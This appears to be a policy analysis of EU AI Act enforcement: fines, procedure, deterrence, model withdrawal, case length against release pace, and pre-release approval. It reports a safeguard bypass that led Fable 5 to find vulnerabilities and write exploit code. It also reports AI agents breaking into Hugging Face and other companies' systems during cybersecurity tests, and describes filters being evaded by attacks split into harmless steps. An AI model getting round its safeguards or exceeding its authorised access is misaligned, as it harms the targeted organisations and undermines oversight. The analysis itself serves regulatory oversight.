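Article 101 has no lower maximum fine for companies that ignore information requests or deny access. Lawfare reports one, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that this tier belongs to Article 99(5), which punishes false information given to notified bodies or national authorities. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €200 million under the lower tier and €600 million under Article 101. Under the lower tier, hiding a damaging test result might cost a company less than admitting the infringement, but under Article 101 the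 maximum is the same for both.

The law firm Freshfields interprets "turnover" as the whole corporate group's turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion in a group with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine would then be €9 billion. It would be €60 million if only the developer's turnover counted. Article 101 refers only to providers and "their" turnover, so such a developer would probably contest the group figure.

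The Commission must also prove that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When it sets the fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", which build up for as long as a company fails to comply, but neither expressly allows the Commission to impose them. The Digital Services Act does give the Commission that power. In July 2026, the Commission ordered the shopping platform AliExpress to submit an action plan by 20 October or risk such payments, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). A model provider that ignores a measure faces no daily charge, so it can keep the model on sale while the Commission prepares a case for a fine.

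### The procedure for a fine

A case moves through these steps:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It has no duty to do so, and it can request information, access and measures beforehand.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the company did wrong.
3. The company can ask to see the Commission's file, and has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
4. The Commission imposes a fine, or closes the proceedings by a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, that provider can comment before the Commission closes it.
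5. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

None of these steps has a maximum length.

#### The reply

CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks to reply, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on a minimum of 21 days and can allow more.

The Commission kept the 50-page limit, despite CCIA Europe's request for exceptions. At the permitted 4,700 characters a page, that allows 235,000 characters, about the length of a short book. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count. The time limit is harder to meet, because a company might have to rerun technical tests within three weeks to rebut a finding about its model, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The company should therefore preserve the tested version and its test records as soon as an investigation begins.

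#### The file

A company cannot see the file until it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's confidential information removed. The Commission normally gives access to the unredacted file only to a limited number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company, who cannot pass on what they read.

These restrictions make sense because the file may contain a competitor's safety tests or a customer's complaint, though CCIA Europe thought they still protected trade secrets too weakly. But the restrictions also make a technical defence harder, because the engineers who know the model best cannot read all the evidence. The company should choose its outside experts early, since the regulation does not pause the 21 days while they wait for access.

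Even these experts cannot access some documents, including internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel. The Commission can still use and disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

#### The court

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, whereas in many other cases EU judges can only decide whether the Commission acted lawfully. A company that appeals therefore risks a higher fine, though the prospect of a lower one will usually matter more to it.

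#### The time limit

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it stops. Any step in the investigation, including an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

Suppose a company stops an infringement on 1 March 2027. If the Commission takes no action, the period for imposing a fine ends on 1 March 2032. If the Commission sends an information request about the infringement on 1 February 2032, it has until 1 February 2037. A further step in 2036 would extend the period again, but only to 1 March 2037, ten years after the infringement stopped. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

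CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the period instead of restarting it. The present rule does let the Commission keep a case from expiring with very little work. But test results and internal messages may take years to come out, and companies that hid them well would benefit from a short period.

### Whether the fine deters

A fine deters a company from breaking the rules if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it would gain. For example, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, whose maximum fine is €600 million, might consider skipping most of its safety testing to release a model a month early. That saving is realistic, because the Code suggests a minimum of about a month for most tests.

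The company's monthly turnover is about €1.67 billion. If the new model raises that by 15% from the day of release, releasing it a month early brings in an extra €250 million. A certain and immediate fine of €600 million would be 2.4 times that amount.

A real fine is neither certain nor immediate. Its expected cost in today's money is:

expected cost = p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability that the company pays a fine, F is the amount, r is the yearly return the company could earn on the money in the meantime, and t is the number of years before it pays. The table assumes a return of 10%. The 20% probability and the four-year delay are also assumptions, not forecasts.

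| Fine | Expected cost | Compared with the €250 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum, certain, paid at once | €600 million | 2.4 times as much |
| Maximum, certain, paid after four years | €410 million | 1.6 times as much |
| Maximum, 20% likely, paid at once | €120 million | About half |
| Maximum, 20% likely, paid after four years | €82 million | About a third |
| Half the maximum, 20% likely, paid after four years | €41 million | About a sixth |

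The 20% chance of paying reduces the fine's expected cost by four fifths, while the four-year delay reduces it by about a third. With that delay, the maximum fine would have to be 61% likely for its expected cost to match the gain. A fine of half the maximum would cost less than the gain even if it were certain, because €300 million paid in four years is equivalent to about €205 million today.

Raising the maximum fine would help less than one might expect. If the probability stayed at 20% and the delay at four years, the maximum would have to be about 9% of turnover to match the gain. According to Lawfare, the maximum is 6% under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the EU's data protection law. Hiring more investigators could have a greater effect by making detection more likely.

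The result depends heavily on the assumption that the new model raises revenue by 15%. If it raised revenue by less than about 5%, even an expected fine of €82 million would exceed the gain from the extra month. Revenue also overstates the gain, because running a model is expensive. If only half the extra revenue were profit, the gain would be €125 million, which is still more than €82 million.

Delay may even increase the fine for a fast-growing company. In EU competition cases, the Commission bases the maximum on turnover in the year before its decision, and it would probably read Article 101 the same way. If the company grew by 30% a year, the maximum would reach €1.7 billion after four years. A 20% chance of paying that would have an expected cost of €234 million in today's money, nearly as much as the gain. But the Commission would not have to impose a higher fine because the maximum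 had risen.

Withdrawal could worry the company more than a fine. Suppose it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and half of that depends on the new model. Taking the model off the EU market would then cost it about €167 million a month, so its losses would reach the maximum fine in less than four months. The Commission can also request withdrawal without first opening proceedings for a fine. The threat works only if companies believe the Commission would carry it out, which depends partly on how many European customers withdrawal would also hurt.

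### What withdrawal can reverse

Withdrawal can prevent future use of a model, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. How much future use it can prevent depends on who holds copies of the model and who has built on it.

#### A model available only through the provider

If a model runs only on the provider's computers, the provider can switch it off within hours. An example from the United States shows how this works, although the government there acted under export control law, not a law like the AI Act.

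Anthropic released two closely related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered it three days later to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. An order limited to the EU would be easier to follow, because companies can check a customer's location and billing address. Some users would get around these checks with foreign accounts or by disguising their location.

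The government was worried about a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

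The order quickly got a safeguard improved, but it is less clear that it made anyone safer in the meantime. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Those models stayed on the market throughout. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but others can check it by giving the same task to the same models.

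Before requesting a withdrawal, the Commission would also have to consider whether the model gives people an ability that they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. The Commission could use similar criteria to decide when a concern is "serious and substantiated", though it should not let providers set the scores.

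#### A model built into European products

Many companies do not deal directly with a model's provider. They may use the model through a cloud platform or buy software built on it. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it had to re-enable access on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms separately from its own services.

If these products send each request to the provider's computers, switching off the model is still effective, but every product that depends on it stops working unless its maker has an alternative. Cornelißen advises developers to build their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and suggests that project managers rehearse a move to another supplier. Even then, a replacement model may respond differently to the same instructions. A firm that summarises medical records would need to test the new model before relying on it, because an untested model could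 put patients at risk.

The Commission therefore has good reason to choose a restriction over a full withdrawal. It could request that the provider:

- take no new customers but give existing ones a date by which to switch
- disable only the dangerous function, such as letting the model run programs unsupervised
- limit the model to vetted users
- send customers' requests to an older version

Each option leaves part of the risk in place. An immediate shutdown would still be justified if people were using the model in attacks on hospitals, but not for missing documentation.

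Switching off the provider's computers does not stop a copy that a large customer runs itself under licence. The provider could stop supplying updates and demand the copy back under the contract, but the customer may not cooperate. Article 93 applies to the model's provider, so the authority that supervises the customer's product might have to act separately.

#### A model whose weights people have downloaded

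Withdrawal is least effective when the provider has published a model's weights. The provider can remove the files from its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

Mitigation is no easier, because people who want the dangerous version will keep it even if the provider publishes a safer one, and later updates will not restore safeguards they have removed.

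The model's size limits who can use a copy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, that model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory. With the same compression, the model in the earlier example, which has at least 400 billion parameters, would need at least 200 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. But a criminal group could rent a suitable server, and computers outside the EU would be beyond the Commission's reach.

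Removing the official files would still make the model harder to find and discourage law-abiding companies from building on it, and commercial hosting services may drop it. This could considerably reduce accidents and casual misuse, but it would do little against a determined attacker, who would probably worry the Commission most. The order would be most effective in the first hours after the files were published, before many people had copied them.

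#### Harm that has already happened

Even completely shutting down a model does not undo what it has already produced or helped people do. If a model has found a flaw in a hospital's software and written code to exploit it, the code will still work after the model is gone, until the hospital repairs the flaw. An attacker who stole data with the model's help still has the data, and a person who learned from the model how to make a pathogen still knows how.

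The model's abilities can also survive in other models if another developer collected its answers and used them as training data before the shutdown. The Commission would have to treat the resulting model as a separate case, and might not know it exists.

A provider that keeps records of how people used its model may be able to limit some of this damage by identifying suspicious users, warning their victims and telling software companies which flaws to fix. When the Commission requests a withdrawal, it should also ask the provider to preserve these records and help the people affected, since turning the model off does neither. The provider has no such records for downloaded weights, because the model ran on other people's computers.

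Fines go to the EU budget, so a hospital that wants compensation for harm has to seek it from the company separately.

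## How long a case takes compared with how often models are released

The Act sets no maximum length for an investigation, an evaluation or proceedings for a fine, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each been releasing a new top model about every nine weeks. One objection to supervising models after release is that the Commission will spend its time on models that their developers have already replaced. The strength of this objection depends on how long a case takes, how much each model differs from the one before, and whether an order about one model also covers the next.

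### How often new models come out

For this comparison, a major release is a model with a new version number that is the most capable its developer offers outside the company. Its release date is the first day outsiders can use it, even if only selected customers have access, because such limited access can already count as placing the model on the market.

This leaves out cheaper models and specialised ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for programming. It also leaves out Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because Anthropic had already given some customers the stronger Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one release, since Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it has made safe for general use.

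| Company | Model | First available | Days since the company's previous major release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Start of count |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 64 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Start of count |
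| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 61 |
| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |

The average interval between releases is 65 days for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Since the period in the table, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.1 and then 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were out by 17 November 2026, when the research group Epoch AI published tests of them. Counting these newer models, the average is at most 67 days for either company. Google released models less often over the period in the table, though it had reached Gemini 4 by December 2026.

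A looser definition would give much shorter intervals between releases. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi noted that Anthropic had published long technical reports on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in close succession. If all four count, Anthropic released a model every three weeks between April and June 2026.

Release dates also depend on how a company stages its launches. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview, with general availability to follow. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September and says it also went to a limited set of organisations first. The 69-day gap before Astra is close to OpenAI's own average, although Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* remarked that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace. Governments can also change the schedule. Constellation Research reported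 that OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview while it waited for the US government to sign off, and Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for 19 days in June.

#### New versions and new models

The law counts all versions from one pre-training run as one model. Outsiders rarely know which releases share a run, so they cannot calculate the interval between legally new models. A rough upper estimate for OpenAI is 392 days, the time from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its site in Texas, which suggests a large new run, but some GPT-5 versions may also have had new runs, which would make the interval shorter.

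Even so, 69 days can make a practical difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluation of Sol's ability to act on its own would have understated Astra's ability.

### How fast the Commission has moved before

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Two early cases under that act show how much the length of a case can vary.

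The faster case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without properly assessing the risk of addiction, a failure similar to the one Article 55 of the AI Act is meant to prevent. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It then committed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU for good, and the Commission made that commitment binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened.

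The Commission opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, on 18 December 2023. It sent preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million on 5 December 2025, 718 days after opening the case. The decision covered X's misleading "verified" checkmarks, its inadequate public record of advertisements and the obstacles it created for researchers who wanted data. The Commission had still not finished the part of the case about illegal content.

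| Case | Opened | Outcome | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
| X | 18 December 2023 | Fine, 5 December 2025 | 718 |

These two cases are at opposite ends of the range, so their average would mean little. TikTok gave up one feature in two countries and kept its main product. A model developer that had to withdraw its best model would lose much more and probably fight harder.

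A disputed AI case may also take longer than the X case did. Anyone with an account could see the checkmarks, but the Commission may have to test a model for weeks to find a dangerous ability. According to Lawfare, the Digital Services Act's enforcers also had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

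Both durations start on the day the Commission opened proceedings. But under the AI Act, the Commission can request a restriction or withdrawal without opening proceedings, so a cooperative provider could change its model in less than the 105 days TikTok's case took.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that AI models change faster than X's checkmarks did. The checkmarks worked in much the same way at the end of the case as at the beginning, so a late decision was still about something people used. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about 11 major models during a case of the same length.

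### The first case under the AI Act

In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI had disclosed this by 22 July, when Pană (2026) reported it in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies, also during cybersecurity tests.

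According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had briefed them about the incidents before going public. One official said they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. They could not yet do so, because the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. The regulation that governs evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

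#### Two rounds of requests

Sources date the Commission's information requests to late August, 1 September or October. Most of the confusion comes from treating two rounds as one.

The earlier round of requests went out in the last week of August. Mätzler dates it to 24 August, and Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the same day that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September. That cannot be right for the first requests if Euractiv and Borak had already reported them on 26 August.

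Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security, covering protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how the companies monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. The figure of more than 30 companies refers to a separate set of questions about copyright.

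The later round concerned the summer's incidents. *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*, a report from early September, already distinguished the Commission's contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity from the general requests. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites a Euronews report of 14 October.

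*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also dates these requests to October, so the Commission must have sent them in the first two weeks of the month. It wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic may have received the August questions as well.

#### Where the case stood in December

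On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The October headlines had therefore used "investigation" to refer to these requests, not to proceedings that could end in a fine.

| Date in 2026 | The case | New models |
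| --- | --- | --- |
| By 22 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers take effect | |
| 24 August | First general requests | |
| 3 September | | GPT-6 Astra |
| 1–14 October | Requests about the incidents | |
| By 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 4 December | Replies still under assessment | |

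In the 135 days from 22 July to 4 December, each company released two major models. The new models were also stronger in cybersecurity, the subject of the case. Constellation Research described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability. In its technical report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called their overall cyber abilities the strongest of any model it had released. Anthropic also said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about risk.

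This pace was not unusually slow for the Commission. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, 115 days after that law's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. By 4 December, it had held its AI Act powers for 124 days. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Proceedings opened in December or January would fall within that period.

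The research exemption could still block a formal case. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court had to decide whether the Act allows that, the case could take much longer.

### How many successors come out before an order

The total time for a case, T, is the sum of four steps:

T = D + I + E + M

The AI Office takes D days to detect the problem, I days to obtain information, E days to carry out an evaluation and M days to order a measure, for a total of T days. If the company releases a major model every R days, it will release about T ÷ R successors before the order.

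The law itself requires little delay. The only minimum in these steps is the 21 days allowed for answering preliminary findings, which applies only if the Commission wants to impose a fine.

The figures in the table therefore come from experience or from assumptions. All durations are in days.

| Step | Legal minimum | Urgent case | Ordinary case | Contested case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
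| Detect (D) | None | 5 (deadline in the Code of Practice) | 30 (assumed) | 30 (assumed) |
| Obtain information (I) | None | 7 (assumed) | 60 (partly observed) | 124 (observed, OpenAI and Anthropic case) |
| Evaluate (E) | None | 14 (assumed) | 56 (assumed) | Included below |
| Order a measure (M) | None, but 21 before a fine | 7 (assumed) | 30 (assumed) | 718 (observed, X case) |
| **Total (T)** | | **33** | **176** | **872** |
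| Successors if R = 65 (OpenAI's average) | | 0.5 | 2.7 | 13.4 |
| Successors if R = 93 (Google's shortest interval in the release table) | | 0.4 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Successors if R = 392 (GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra) | | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

#### The urgent case

The urgent case assumes a serious cybersecurity breach that the company reports on the last day the Code allows, followed by short deadlines and two weeks of testing. Such a case would usually end before the next major release.

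A case could be even shorter, because the Commission can request a restriction without an evaluation and may be able to order an interim measure. The US order against Fable 5 came only three days after the model's release. When the danger is urgent, the number of successors is a poor measure of whether a case is quick enough, because an attacker can do a great deal of damage in 33 days with a model that nobody has replaced.

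#### The ordinary case

For the ordinary case, the 60 days for information are based on the October requests. The Commission was still assessing the answers at least 51 days after it sent those requests. The 56 days for evaluation consist of two weeks to consult the AI Board and draft the access decision, two weeks for the company to provide access, and four weeks for the tests.

Two weeks for access may be optimistic. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, its staff met EU officials four or five times without offering to let them inspect or run the company's models, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. OpenAI had proposed direct access to its latest system. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, at least 55 days after the announcement. Access should come faster now that companies risk a fine for refusing,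 but they can still argue about the conditions.

Detection could also take much longer than 30 days. In September, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a further security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but it could not have relied on a report to learn of it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

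Under these assumptions, OpenAI would have released two more major models by the time of the order, and a third would be due 19 days later. The order would still have some effect, because companies keep older models in service. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it sent questions on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8. But most people who wanted OpenAI's best model would already be using one that the AI Office had not evaluated.

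#### The contested case

In the contested case, the company disputes every step and changes nothing until the Commission fines it. The 124 days for information run from the start of the Commission's powers to 4 December. The 718 days from the opening of proceedings to the fine come from the X case.

Political pressure could make a case take longer. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A company can also delay a case by disputing a request or a decision, and the delay does it little harm because it can keep selling the model.

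After thirteen successors, an order to withdraw the original model would be almost useless, though the fine could still discourage the company from doing the same thing again. But if, as in the last row, OpenAI starts a new model in the legal sense only about once a year, an ordinary case would usually end before the next model came out. The Commission could then apply its findings to the updates released in the meantime, if it checked whether they had changed the risk.

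The case against OpenAI has already taken 135 days. If the Commission opens proceedings on 15 January 2027 and moves as fast as it did in the TikTok Lite case, it will finish on 30 April 2027, 282 days after 22 July 2026. At one release every 65 days, about four successor models will have been released by then. If the Commission moves at the pace of the X case, it will finish on 2 January 2029, after about fourteen successors.

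### When a finding carries over to the next model

T ÷ R measures the problem correctly only if the Commission has to start again with each new model. Defenders of the Act can reply that its duties fall on the provider, which uses the same safety framework, security and staff for one model after another. If the Commission shows that any of these is inadequate, the provider has to improve it for later models too.

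The wording of the Act partly supports this. Article 91 lets the Commission request information to assess "compliance of the provider", but Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall "the model". An order to withdraw GPT-6 Astra would probably cover GPT-6.2 Astra if both came from the same pre-training run, but it would not cover a model from a new run.

Mitigation measures are only partly tied to one model. The evidence for them comes from evaluating a particular model, but a measure could be a change to the company's testing or monitoring, which would affect every later model.

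Binding commitments are the best way to cover successor models. In the European Commission's text, a provider offers them "to address a systemic risk", and the wording is not tied to a single model. In the TikTok case, the company promised to withdraw its rewards programme and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. An AI company could similarly promise to apply a safeguard to all its later models above a certain level of ability.

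Without a commitment, a finding about one model is not formally binding for the next, but it makes the next case easier. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and a company that has already read the Commission's objections can hardly claim that it repeated the mistake innocently.

A second case should also take less time. If the AI Office already knows which documents to request and which tests to repeat, it might need 14 days to gather information, 28 to evaluate the model and 14 to issue the order. Adding 30 days for detection gives a total of 86 days, enough time for 1.3 successor models to be released instead of 2.7. These figures are also assumptions, but the saving is plausible if the same people handle both cases.

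#### Findings that should last

Carry-over works best when the fault lies in how the company operates, because releasing a new model does not fix that kind of fault. If anyone with a stolen password can copy a company's model weights, its next model is in danger too. The fault also persists if a company's testing team never tries hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, or if the company does not report incidents.

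The Commission's questions about the summer's incidents concern how OpenAI and Anthropic contain and monitor their models, so the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 has not made the case outdated. If anything, the new models' stronger cyber abilities make good containment more important. A binding commitment on how either company runs the kind of tests involved in the incidents would still be useful after several more releases.

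Frequent releases can also help the Commission, because each new top model should come with its own Model Report. The AI Office can use it to check whether the company has corrected a known fault, without waiting for another incident. But more releases also mean more reading. Anthropic's public technical report on Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and the next one to more than 200. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, covers the later report by focusing on what had changed. The AI Office could save time by asking each company for a list of changes since its last report.

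#### Findings that new abilities defeat

A finding about what a model can do, or how well a safeguard contains it, may no longer hold after the next release. Suppose the Commission tests a model that can find flaws in software but cannot exploit them without expert help. The company agrees to block requests for complete attack code, and the filter works well. Its next model can carry out a whole attack by itself over several hours, in steps that each look harmless. The company has kept its promise and the filter still passes the old test, but blocking requests for complete attack code no longer addresses the main danger.

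A favourable evaluation of a model goes out of date sooner than an unfavourable one. If a filter fails to stop one model from helping with cyberattacks, it will probably also fail with a more capable successor, so the Commission can reasonably ask the company to prove otherwise. If the filter works, that is much weaker evidence about the successor, which may be able to cause harm in ways that nobody tested. A company should therefore not be able to answer concerns about a new model by citing the Commission's favourable evaluation of an old one.

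A company can also weaken a finding by changing its framework. If the Commission criticises the framework's risk tiers, the company can replace them and argue that the criticism no longer applies. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the new tiers were better.

For these reasons, a commitment meant to cover several models should include conditions that trigger a review. It could require new tests whenever a model can complete much longer tasks than its predecessor, gains access to new tools or reaches a higher risk tier. The company would usually know before release whether a model meets one of these conditions, because the Code already requires it to test for dangerous abilities. Nobody can write a condition for an ability that neither the company nor the AI Office has thought of. In that case, the AI Office has to start a new evaluation after the model is already in use.

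## What approval before release would add and what it would cost

Pre-release approval would matter most when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, because the model would stay off the market until its provider convinced an authority that it was safe enough.

Farrell, who works on EU policy at the think tank Pour Demain, wants the EU to add such a rule when it next revises the AI Act. Farrell points out that EU law does not usually let companies decide for themselves when to put medicines, aircraft, chemicals or medical devices into use. Castro argues against pre-release approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. Castro compares models to software, publishing and speech, where American law punishes harm afterwards instead of requiring permission first.

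Neither comparison settles much. A model can write an essay, which resembles publishing, and can also break into a company's network, which does not. The case for approval depends on four claims:

- Some of the harm cannot be reversed.
- The provider would not bear the full cost of the harm.
- An authority could detect the danger in advance.
- The delay would cost less than the harm it avoided.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

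Withdrawing a model does not recover published weights or stolen data. A check before release can prevent this kind of harm, which no later order can reverse.

An opponent can reply that refusing a licence only postpones the danger, because other developers will soon release models with the same abilities and no safeguards. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels research institute CEPS, puts the gap between the best closed models and comparable open ones at about six months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Next Web, developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in a blind comparison of coding ability.

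Delay is still useful if defenders use the time. CEPS describes the six months as a window in which they could prepare, and software companies can fix many flaws in that time. Delay works less well against biological weapons. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments, notes that stockpiles and disease surveillance take years to build. A few weeks would hardly help, unless the authority used them to demand better safeguards.

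EU approval would also cover only the EU market. If a company released its model elsewhere first, a criminal abroad could use it against a European hospital while the hospital's security staff waited for access. The Commission might still improve safety worldwide, because companies often build one set of safeguards for all their customers. But a licence that only Europe required could leave Europeans more vulnerable to cyberattacks for a while.

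### Who pays for the harm

The risk of losing customers gives a company a good reason to prevent ordinary failures of its model, but a weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be its customers. If the provider in the earlier example caused €100 billion of damage, its maximum fine of €600 million would equal 0.6% of the damage.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out in 1984 when this kind of gap justifies rules in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares lawsuits brought after an accident with safety rules that apply whether or not an accident happens. Shavell's answer turns on four factors:

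| Factor | Penalties afterwards work better if | Rules in advance work better if | How the most advanced AI models compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the authority | The authority knows more | The company knows its model best, but governments may know more about attackers and weapons |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what the company owns | A pandemic could cost more than any AI company is worth |
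| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims can trace the harm and will sue | The harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace | An attack may not reveal which model the attacker used |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so few cases arise | Checking everyone is cheap | There are few providers, but each check needs scarce experts |

A company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, or might escape a lawsuit, and both possibilities favour a check before release. Knowledge of the risks mostly favours penalties, and administrative cost could favour either. The case for a check is weaker for smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice, because the company can pay and the customer knows whom to sue.

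In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell showed that liability and regulation generally work best together. A regulator knows too little to set the right standard for each company, and under liability alone, companies that might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full take too little care.

The AI Act doesn't fit exactly on either side of this comparison. The Commission can fine a provider for skipping a risk assessment even if no one is hurt, so the fine does not have to match the harm a catastrophe would cause. The remaining weakness is that a skipped assessment may go unnoticed. Requiring approval would address this, because the company could not sell the model until someone had examined its evidence.

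Companies sometimes hold a model back voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That restraint lasts only until a less careful competitor builds a similar model. Anthropic itself writes that "self-assessment is not enough" and that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks.

### Whether an authority would find the danger

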